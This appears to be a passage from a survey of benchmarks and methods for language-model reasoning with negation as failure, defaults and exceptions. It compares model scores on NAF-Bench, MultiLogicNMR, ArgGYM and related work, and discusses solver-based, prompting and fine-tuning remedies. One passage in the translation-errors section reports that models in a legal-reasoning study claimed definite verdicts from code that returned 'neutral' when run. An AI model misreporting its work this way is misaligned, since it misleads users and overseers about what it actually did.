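The two weaker models in NAF-Bench did reasonably well only when the readings agreed. On theories with no relevant loop, Llama3-8B answered 78% of questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1 81%. On the other three groups, their scores ranged from 30% to 52%, although the theories were about the same size. Qwen2.5-coder scored between 62% and 72% on all four groups. In a separate set of theories, increasing the size had little effect on any of the three models' scores.

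Some of the language models' correct answers were accidental. When a theory has no stable model, a language model that misses this and follows the rules forward will answer "yes", which is also the skeptical answer. Llama3-8B got 25 skeptical answers right on the thirty such theories, but none of its explanations mentioned that there was no stable model. It got only two right when the prompt asked for the credulous reading of the same theories, where the answer is "no". Qwen2.5-coder got 23 right under the skeptical reading and 3 under the credulous one.

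DeepSeek-R1's 31% on the well-founded reading, by contrast, understates the model's reasoning. When the correct answer was "undefined", 80% of its explanations reached that conclusion, but only 26% were followed by the matching option.

Newer open-weight models do better. The NAF-Bench leaderboard uses a separate set of 77 theories, some of which require searching through many combinations. On these, Gemma4-31B scored 98.7% on the well-founded reading, 100% on SLDNF, 85.7% on credulous questions and 77.9% on skeptical ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 58% and 86%. The published leaderboard includes none of the frontier models.

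### The reading that models choose for themselves

When the prompt asked only for common sense and did not specify a reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on all 120 theories. They answered "yes" to questions like "Is the library open?" They answered "cannot be determined" to questions like "Is Eve at the desk?" and to questions about theories with no stable model.

In effect, the models gave an answer if there was at least one consistent way to resolve the loop and every such way led to that answer. Otherwise they declined to answer. This matches none of the four readings. It differs from the skeptical reading on Eve and on theories with no stable model, and from the well-founded semantics on whether the library is open.

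The models' own policy avoids the apparent faults of both. Under it, the library is open whoever is at the desk, and one loop with no solution does not make every statement acceptable. But a rulebook may require a different policy. If Frank's fact is deleted, someone who wants credulous answers expects the answer that Eve is at the desk, but these models would probably answer that it cannot be determined unless the prompt asked for the credulous reading.

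o4-mini followed a similar policy on most theories with loops, but was oddly hesitant on the simplest ones. It answered "cannot be determined" for 18 of the 30 theories on which all four readings agree that the answer is "yes". The open-weight models followed no consistent policy.

### Defaults that compete

*MultiLogicNMR(er)* (Xiu and Liu, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which rules with "unless" can lead to several coherent sets of conclusions, called extensions. In Reiter's default logic, extensions are the counterparts of stable models. The paper illustrates the benchmark with two competing default rules about a patient with chest pain. Chest pain normally suggests acid reflux, but the patient then turns out to be short of breath as well, and under a second rule the two symptoms together suggest a heart attack.

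When both symptoms are stated, one extension contains acid reflux and the other a heart attack. A credulous reader accepts each diagnosis as possible, while a skeptical reader accepts neither. Deleting "John is short of breath" leaves only the extension with acid reflux, so the skeptical reader can again conclude that John has acid reflux. The credulous reader had already accepted that diagnosis and now no longer accepts a heart attack.

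The benchmark's theories have about 12 facts, 10 rules and one to five extensions, and the possible answers are true, false and unknown. Models that received only a prompt averaged about 50% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing.

| Respondent | Skeptical (%) | Credulous (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, with examples | 52.6 | 52.6 |
| o3-mini, with examples | 51.9 | 67.6 |
| Gemma3-27B, with examples and a solving method | 61.0 | 61.5 |
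| Computer science graduate students | 89.3 | 95.4 |

GPT-4o-mini did worst on skeptical questions whose correct answer was "unknown", getting only 116 of 500 right. Xiu and Liu suggest that a model has to find all the extensions to answer these questions reliably. One extension that lacks a statement is enough to show that the statement isn't in every extension, but "unknown" also requires an extension that lacks the opposite statement. Adding more extensions, up to 16, made surprisingly little difference.

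These models are now old, and results on LogicNMR, an earlier benchmark with only one extension per theory, suggest that such scores go out of date quickly. GPT-4o-mini scored 27–32% on 100 LogicNMR samples when prompted directly. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) reported 94.1% on the full test set for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model that reasons before it answers. The prompts and samples differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

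### Birds fly, but not all birds

Rules written in everyday language often take the form "Birds fly", without "all" or "unless". Linguists call such sentences generics. They allow exceptions without listing them, so the reader has to supply the default. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of reasoning with generics. A typical question is whether, given "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", one can reasonably infer that Tweety flies.

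On the 15 least controversial kinds of inference, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Replacing familiar words with invented ones, such as "zarpies", barely changed the pattern of answers, so the answers did not come only from memorized facts about birds.

Two of the patterns can be compared to test the effect of deleting a premise. The first has the premises "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", and the second adds "Tweety doesn't fly". Deleting that sentence should restore the conclusion that Tweety flies. Averaged over all 28 models, accuracy was 80.5% without the sentence and 87.0% with it. Kirkpatrick and Sterken did not report how often a model got both problems in a pair right.

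Many models that drew the right conclusion did not seem to recognise that it might have to be withdrawn. When asked whether "Tweety flies" follows deductively, they should have answered "no", because Tweety could be an exception. Average accuracy on such questions was 25.1%, compared with 74.8% when the premise began with "all" and the correct answer became "yes". The models may have read generics as if they contained "all", or ignored the difference between a reasonable inference and a deductive one. Some may have been inclined to answer "yes".

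Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered accuracy. Among models that had scored above 75%, the average drop was 11 points, though one version of GPT-4o gained 17 points. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read three models' mistakes and found that the models' reasoning sometimes treated exceptions as counterexamples or required deductive proof. All 28 models date from 2024 or earlier, before training models to reason at length became standard.

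### Changing an answer during a conversation

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, gave models default rules about invented things, then added one fact at a time. After each fact, the model had to say whether a given conclusion held. In conversations about default rules, it also had to judge whether the new fact strengthened or weakened the case for that conclusion.

In the default-rule conversations, GPT-5.1 correctly changed its answer in only 3.5% of the turns where it had just answered "yes" and the new fact was an exception that made the correct answer "no". GPT-5-mini recognised that the new fact weakened the conclusion in 95.4% of such turns, but revised its answer in only 20.3%. It did far better when the rules described a hierarchy of categories, where it was as accurate on exceptions as on supporting facts.

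When Qwen3-32B answered without reasoning first, it was 67 percentage points less accurate on exceptions than on supporting facts in the default-rule conversations. Reasoning first reduced the difference to 1 point. GPT-5-mini also reasoned first but still had a difference of 67 points, so reasoning doesn't reliably remove the problem.

GPT-5.1's 3.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score on NAF-Bench come from different tasks as well as different models. NAF-Bench presents the whole theory at once, in a fresh conversation, so the model has no earlier answer to stick to. It is unclear which of these differences matters most.

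As with LogicNMR, one could run these additions in reverse as a deletion test. A model that ignores the exception answers "yes" both before and after the deletion, so it would appear to handle the deletion perfectly if only the second answer were checked. A fair test therefore has to count only the cases in which the model correctly answered "no" before the deletion.

### Explaining what blocks a conclusion

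ArgGYM is one of the few benchmarks that test whether a model can find what is blocking a conclusion. Its theories contain arguments that can defeat one another and rules for which argument wins. A conventional program checks every answer. The 1,440 problems cover twelve tasks, including one in which the model has to work out which conclusions change after a stated update, and how.

| Model | Problems solved completely (%) |
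|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 39.2 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash was close to perfect on several tasks. But when it had to explain why a conclusion failed, by finding the break in its support and the arguments responsible, it solved only 57.5% of the problems completely. Its average partial credit on that task was 93.6%, so most of its answers were nearly right. That may not be enough for someone who wants to know what to delete, since one missed blocker can still block the conclusion. Deveci and colleagues did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models.

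*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, on a related task: writing the exception to a default rule. Each problem presented several small worlds in which some objects violate the default. The model had to write a single rule defining which objects are abnormal, while marking as few as possible. Some problems treated missing facts as false. Others required the rule to work for at least one way of filling in the missing facts, and others for every way.

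Batzoglou then applied the rules to new worlds. In the first two kinds of problem, the rules' most common fault was marking more objects as abnormal than necessary. When a rule had to work no matter how the gaps were filled, it often failed outright in the new worlds, even though it had worked in the worlds the model had seen.

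## What makes models handle missing information more reliably?

Language models handle missing information more reliably when a conventional solver either does the reasoning for them or supplies the answers they train on. But the solver needs an accurate translation of the problem, and a single misread "not" can reverse the effect of removing a premise. Gains from training can disappear when the wording changes. Researchers tested most of these remedies on small or older models. The strongest recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, made no errors on NAF-Bench's main questions once the prompt specified how to interpret "not".

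### Leaving the reasoning to a solver

In the translate-then-solve method, a language model writes the theory as a logic program, and a solver finds the answer under the chosen reading. Bao and colleagues tested this method on 44 NAF-Bench theories under the well-founded semantics. They also tested a prompt that made the model state the value of every fact before answering. The table gives the percentage of readable responses that were correct. The numbers in brackets are correct answers out of all 44, calculated from the published percentages.

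| Model | Direct answer | Values stated first | Translate, then solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 59 (26) | 82 (36) | 95 (42) |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 62 (20) | 69 (25) | 89 (34) |
| Llama3-8B | 49 (21) | 62 (21) | 74 (31) |

The solver applies the reading correctly, so the remaining errors come from the translations. Some programs were unreadable, and others ran but encoded the wrong rules. DeepSeek-R1 wrote six unreadable programs and four that gave a wrong answer, while Llama3-8B wrote two unreadable programs and eleven that gave a wrong answer. Wrong answers are more dangerous than unreadable programs because nothing in the output shows the error. For this reason, *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) follows earlier work in reporting separately how many programs run and how many of those give the right answer.

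NAF-Bench also makes translation fairly easy, because its sentences come from templates and the prompt explains how to write "unless" as a condition with negation as failure. Xiu and Liu tested the same approach on their benchmark of competing default rules. With o3-mini as the translator, accuracy on skeptical questions was 71.3% when the sentences came from templates, but 36.0%, barely better than guessing, after another model had reworded them.

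### How one misread "not" reverses a deletion

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists common translation errors, including when a model adds or drops a "not" or leaves out a premise. For example, suppose Ann is a library member who owes an undisputed fine. Under the library rules, the fine blocks her from borrowing, so deleting it should let her borrow.

| Translation of the rules | May Ann borrow? | After deleting the fine |
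|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | Yes |
| Borrowing rule loses its "not" | Yes | No |
| Borrowing rule uses explicit negation | No | No |
| Suspension rule loses its "not" | Yes | Yes |
| Suspension rule is missing | Yes | Yes |

Without its "not", the borrowing rule lets members borrow if they are suspended. Ann's fine now gives her permission to borrow, and deleting the fine takes that permission away. The path from the fine to "Ann may borrow" now has no "not" instead of one, so by the sign rule, deleting the fine can no longer make that conclusion true, only false.

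A translator can also keep the "not" but choose the wrong kind. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) explains that answer set programs write negation as failure as "not *p*" and explicit negation as "-*p*". If the borrowing rule uses explicit negation, Ann can borrow only if the theory establishes that she is not suspended, and it never does. The program still gives the right answer for the complete theory, so the mistake shows only when someone deletes the fine and Ann still cannot borrow.

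Leaving out the suspension rule has the same effect as deleting it, so Ann may borrow despite her fine.

Such errors are hard to catch automatically. According to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of translation methods, checking a program's meaning is harder than checking its syntax. Solvers can rigorously check only part of the meaning, while a language model can check all of it but without guaranteeing the result.

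A model may also report a solver's verdict without running the solver. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, models presented definite verdicts as the output of code that returned "neutral" when run. Using separate software to run the program and read the result would prevent this, but not the translation errors. Claude wrote the best code in that study and still made programming errors in about a quarter of cases.

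### Using the model for single steps

Xiu and Liu's own system, MultiLogicNMRer, keeps the theory in English instead of translating it into a formal language. Ordinary software runs a solver's algorithm, but a language model carries out most of its steps.

The algorithm keeps one list of statements that are certainly true and another of statements that could still be true, much like the underestimates and overestimates of the well-founded semantics. If the lists stop changing before they match, the algorithm picks a statement that appears only on the second list and continues twice, once assuming the statement is true and once assuming it is false. With the two front-desk rules, for example, trying "Eve is at the desk" both ways leads to both stable models.

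The table compares the methods on skeptical questions, as percentages of correct answers.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini, templates | GPT-4o-mini, reworded | Gemma3-27B, templates | Gemma3-27B, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 52.6 | 38.8 | 53.6 | 45.9 |
| Prompt with examples and the algorithm | 49.2 | 39.4 | 61.0 | 52.8 |
| Translate, then solve | 64.3 | 35.7 | 38.7 | 36.0 |
| Fine-tuning | not tested | not tested | 70.1 | 44.7 |
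| MultiLogicNMRer | 74.9 | 57.5 | 82.0 | 55.8 |

Describing the algorithm in the prompt helped Gemma3-27B somewhat and GPT-4o-mini hardly at all, so most of the gain seems to come from splitting the work into separate model calls. In a further test, accuracy fell sharply when the model had to apply all the rules in one call instead of one rule per call.

MultiLogicNMRer's accuracy also fell on reworded text, partly because the model sometimes treated an exception, such as "except when they are unknown or feel relieved", as a requirement. This has the same effect as dropping a "not", so a system that avoids formal translation can still make that mistake.

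The system makes 100 to 200 calls to a language model for each theory, and newer models may do better without it. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 74.3% on a sample of 100 problems from LogicNMR, well below the 94.1% that Qwen3.5-4B later reached on the full test set without the system.

### Returning the program to the model

*LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver but leaves the final answer to the language model. The model first selects the relevant passages from a long document and summarises them as a graph of concepts and relations. It then writes a program for ErgoAI, a reasoner that lets one rule override another. The system runs the program and gives the model the graph, the program and any results.

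The tests covered six models and used contracts, tax law, clinical trial reports and the rules of Dungeons & Dragons. On average, the method was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of four ordinary prompting methods and 11.8 points more accurate than their average. For statements with exceptions, the gain over the best ordinary method reached 5.5 points on one benchmark, but accuracy fell by 0.8 points on the contracts. It also fell by 3.2 points on tax questions involving negation.

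LOGicalThought discards any part of its program that does not compile and keeps the rest, which creates an unusual weakness when rules have exceptions. If a general rule compiles but its exception does not, the remaining program supports a conclusion that the original document rules out.

Nananukul and colleagues recognise that discarding code can lose important information, so they give the model all the remaining code along with its results. This does not restore the discarded exception, although the graph may still contain it. A system that stopped whenever a sentence failed to compile would avoid the false conclusion, but it would answer fewer questions.

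### Stating each value before answering

The easiest remedy to apply in NAF-Bench was a prompt that made models state every fact's value, since it needs neither a solver nor training. It may help because once a model has written "Ann is suspended: false", it can use that line in a later step instead of having to detect that nothing supports a suspension.

Qwen2.5-coder improved the most, from 26 correct answers to 36. Llama3-8B got 21 right with either prompt, and its percentage rose only because the number of responses with no readable answer increased from one to ten.

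The prompt also included advice about the well-founded semantics, which was to treat an unsupported loop as undefined and carry that value forward. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this advice rather than from writing down the values.

### Fine-tuning on checked reasoning

Bao and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on worked solutions that a solver had checked. On 44 new problems under the well-founded semantics, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy rose from 41% to 91%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 59% to 93%. Further training on pairs of better and worse responses brought Gemma-3-4B to 93%.

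The training problems were small stories, for example about alarms or audits. When Bao and colleagues put the test problems in abstract terms, such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true", the gain disappeared. The model answered 30 of the 44 abstract problems correctly before training and 28 afterwards. Before training, it had answered only 18 of the story versions correctly. It seems to have learned to handle the stories rather than to apply the well-founded semantics in general. Fine-tuning had a similar limit in Xiu and Liu's study, where Gemma3-27B's score fell from 70.1% to 44.7% on reworded text.

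The fine-tuned models answered every question correctly on theories where the four readings disagree, so all their mistakes were on theories with no relevant loop, which include stratified theories like the library. Training on loops may have made the models answer "undefined" slightly too often.

### Training for invariance and sensitivity

To handle deletions well, a model must keep its answer when a deletion makes no difference (invariance) and change it when the correct answer changes (sensitivity). A model needs both, because in the RuleTaker removal test, a network that never changed a true answer would have been right about every irrelevant deletion but wrong about every critical one, and a network that always changed its answer would have had the opposite results.

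*Conflict-Aware Fusion* shows how training for one can damage the other. In that paper, Bao and colleagues trained models in four stages:

1. The model learns from worked solutions that begin by checking the premises.
2. It learns to prefer solutions that stop at a contradiction over solutions that carry on.
3. It receives a penalty if two equivalent wordings of a theory lead to different predictions.
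4. It writes its own solutions and receives a reward of +1 if the answer matches a conventional program's, and −1 if it does not.

For stage 3, take a worked solution of *T* tokens (words or parts of words). Let *p*ₜ and *q*ₜ be the model's probabilities for the next token at position *t* under the two wordings. The penalty is

(1/2*T*) Σₜ [KL(*p*ₜ ‖ *q*ₜ) + KL(*q*ₜ ‖ *p*ₜ)]

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The penalty is zero if the wording makes no difference to the predictions.

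Stage 3 raised accuracy on equivalent wordings from 0.741 to 0.999, but sensitivity to real changes fell from 1.0 to 0.47. The 0.47 matches the average of the two scores for deleted rules and added contradictions in the table below. The table covers Qwen2-1.5B, and its last column is for theories with several rewordings at once.

| Training | Complete theory | Essential rule deleted | Contradiction added | Several rewordings |
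|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages 1 and 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.635 |
| Stages 1 to 3 | 0.812 | 0.590 | 0.344 | 0.993 |
| All four stages | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.773 |

The penalty compares only equivalent theories, so it does not directly reward a model for ignoring a deletion. The model may have reduced the penalty by relying less on the rules overall, which would also make it miss deletions. *Latent Reasoning Does Not Lack Signal, It Lacks Invariance* (2026) similarly warns, about a different method, that greater consistency may make a model's errors more stable instead of correcting them.

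The reward in stage 4 avoids the conflict because the conventional program gives the same answer to equivalent theories and a different answer when a change matters. This reward fully restored sensitivity, but the small model lost some invariance, and its score on combined rewordings fell from 0.993 to 0.773. The larger Qwen3-8B scored 1.000 in all four columns after stage 4.

*Causal Consistency Regularization* (2025) instead trains models to be sensitive to changes, penalising a model if its answer stays the same after a significant change to the logic of its written reasoning. Applied to deletions from a theory with "not", such a penalty could penalise correct answers, because a conclusion may still hold after losing its only proof, just as the bulb still glowed when the circuit lost its switch. A reward based on the correct answer avoids this problem.

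The perfect scores in *Conflict-Aware Fusion* come from theories built on one template, the chain of rules about Anne, which never uses "not". The training data include the same kinds of deletion and contradiction as the test, so a model could succeed by recognising a gap in a familiar chain.

The paper's treatment of contradictions creates one kind of blocking sentence. If the premises contradict each other, every answer counts as false, so deleting the contradictory fact makes all four answers true again. A model with perfect scores on the complete and contradictory theories handles this change by detecting the contradiction rather than by applying negation as failure. To reward correct use of negation as failure, the conventional program would have to evaluate theories with "not" layer by layer, which Bao and colleagues did not try.

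### Listing the complete predicates

A prompt can also list which predicates are complete, as the prompts in ClosureBench do. If the rules contain "not", the list must include the right ones. Suppose someone deletes Ann's only fine. If the records of suspensions are complete, she is not suspended and may borrow. If only the list of fines is declared complete, she may still have an unrecorded suspension, and the deletion gives no reason to let her borrow.

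Nor can a declaration restore a lost record, or choose between readings of a loop such as the front-desk rules.

Models may also fail to apply the list. Several did in ClosureBench, although Belardinelli and colleagues reminded them in every prompt that a missing statement about a complete predicate is false even if nothing denies it. In the test with one complete and one partial source, Mistral Medium 3.5 gave the right truth value 91.6% of the time, but got the truth value, the source and the treatment of missing information all right only 79.3% of the time.

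Software could apply the list instead. The model would answer every question under the open-world assumption, and a short program would then change "unknown" to "false" wherever the predicate is complete. On ClosureBench, this should remove nearly all of Mistral Medium's errors, which were mostly on local questions about complete predicates. Belardinelli and colleagues did not test such a combination. This method would not be enough for rules with "not", because the program would have to apply the list to each "not" condition before the model drew any conclusion from it.
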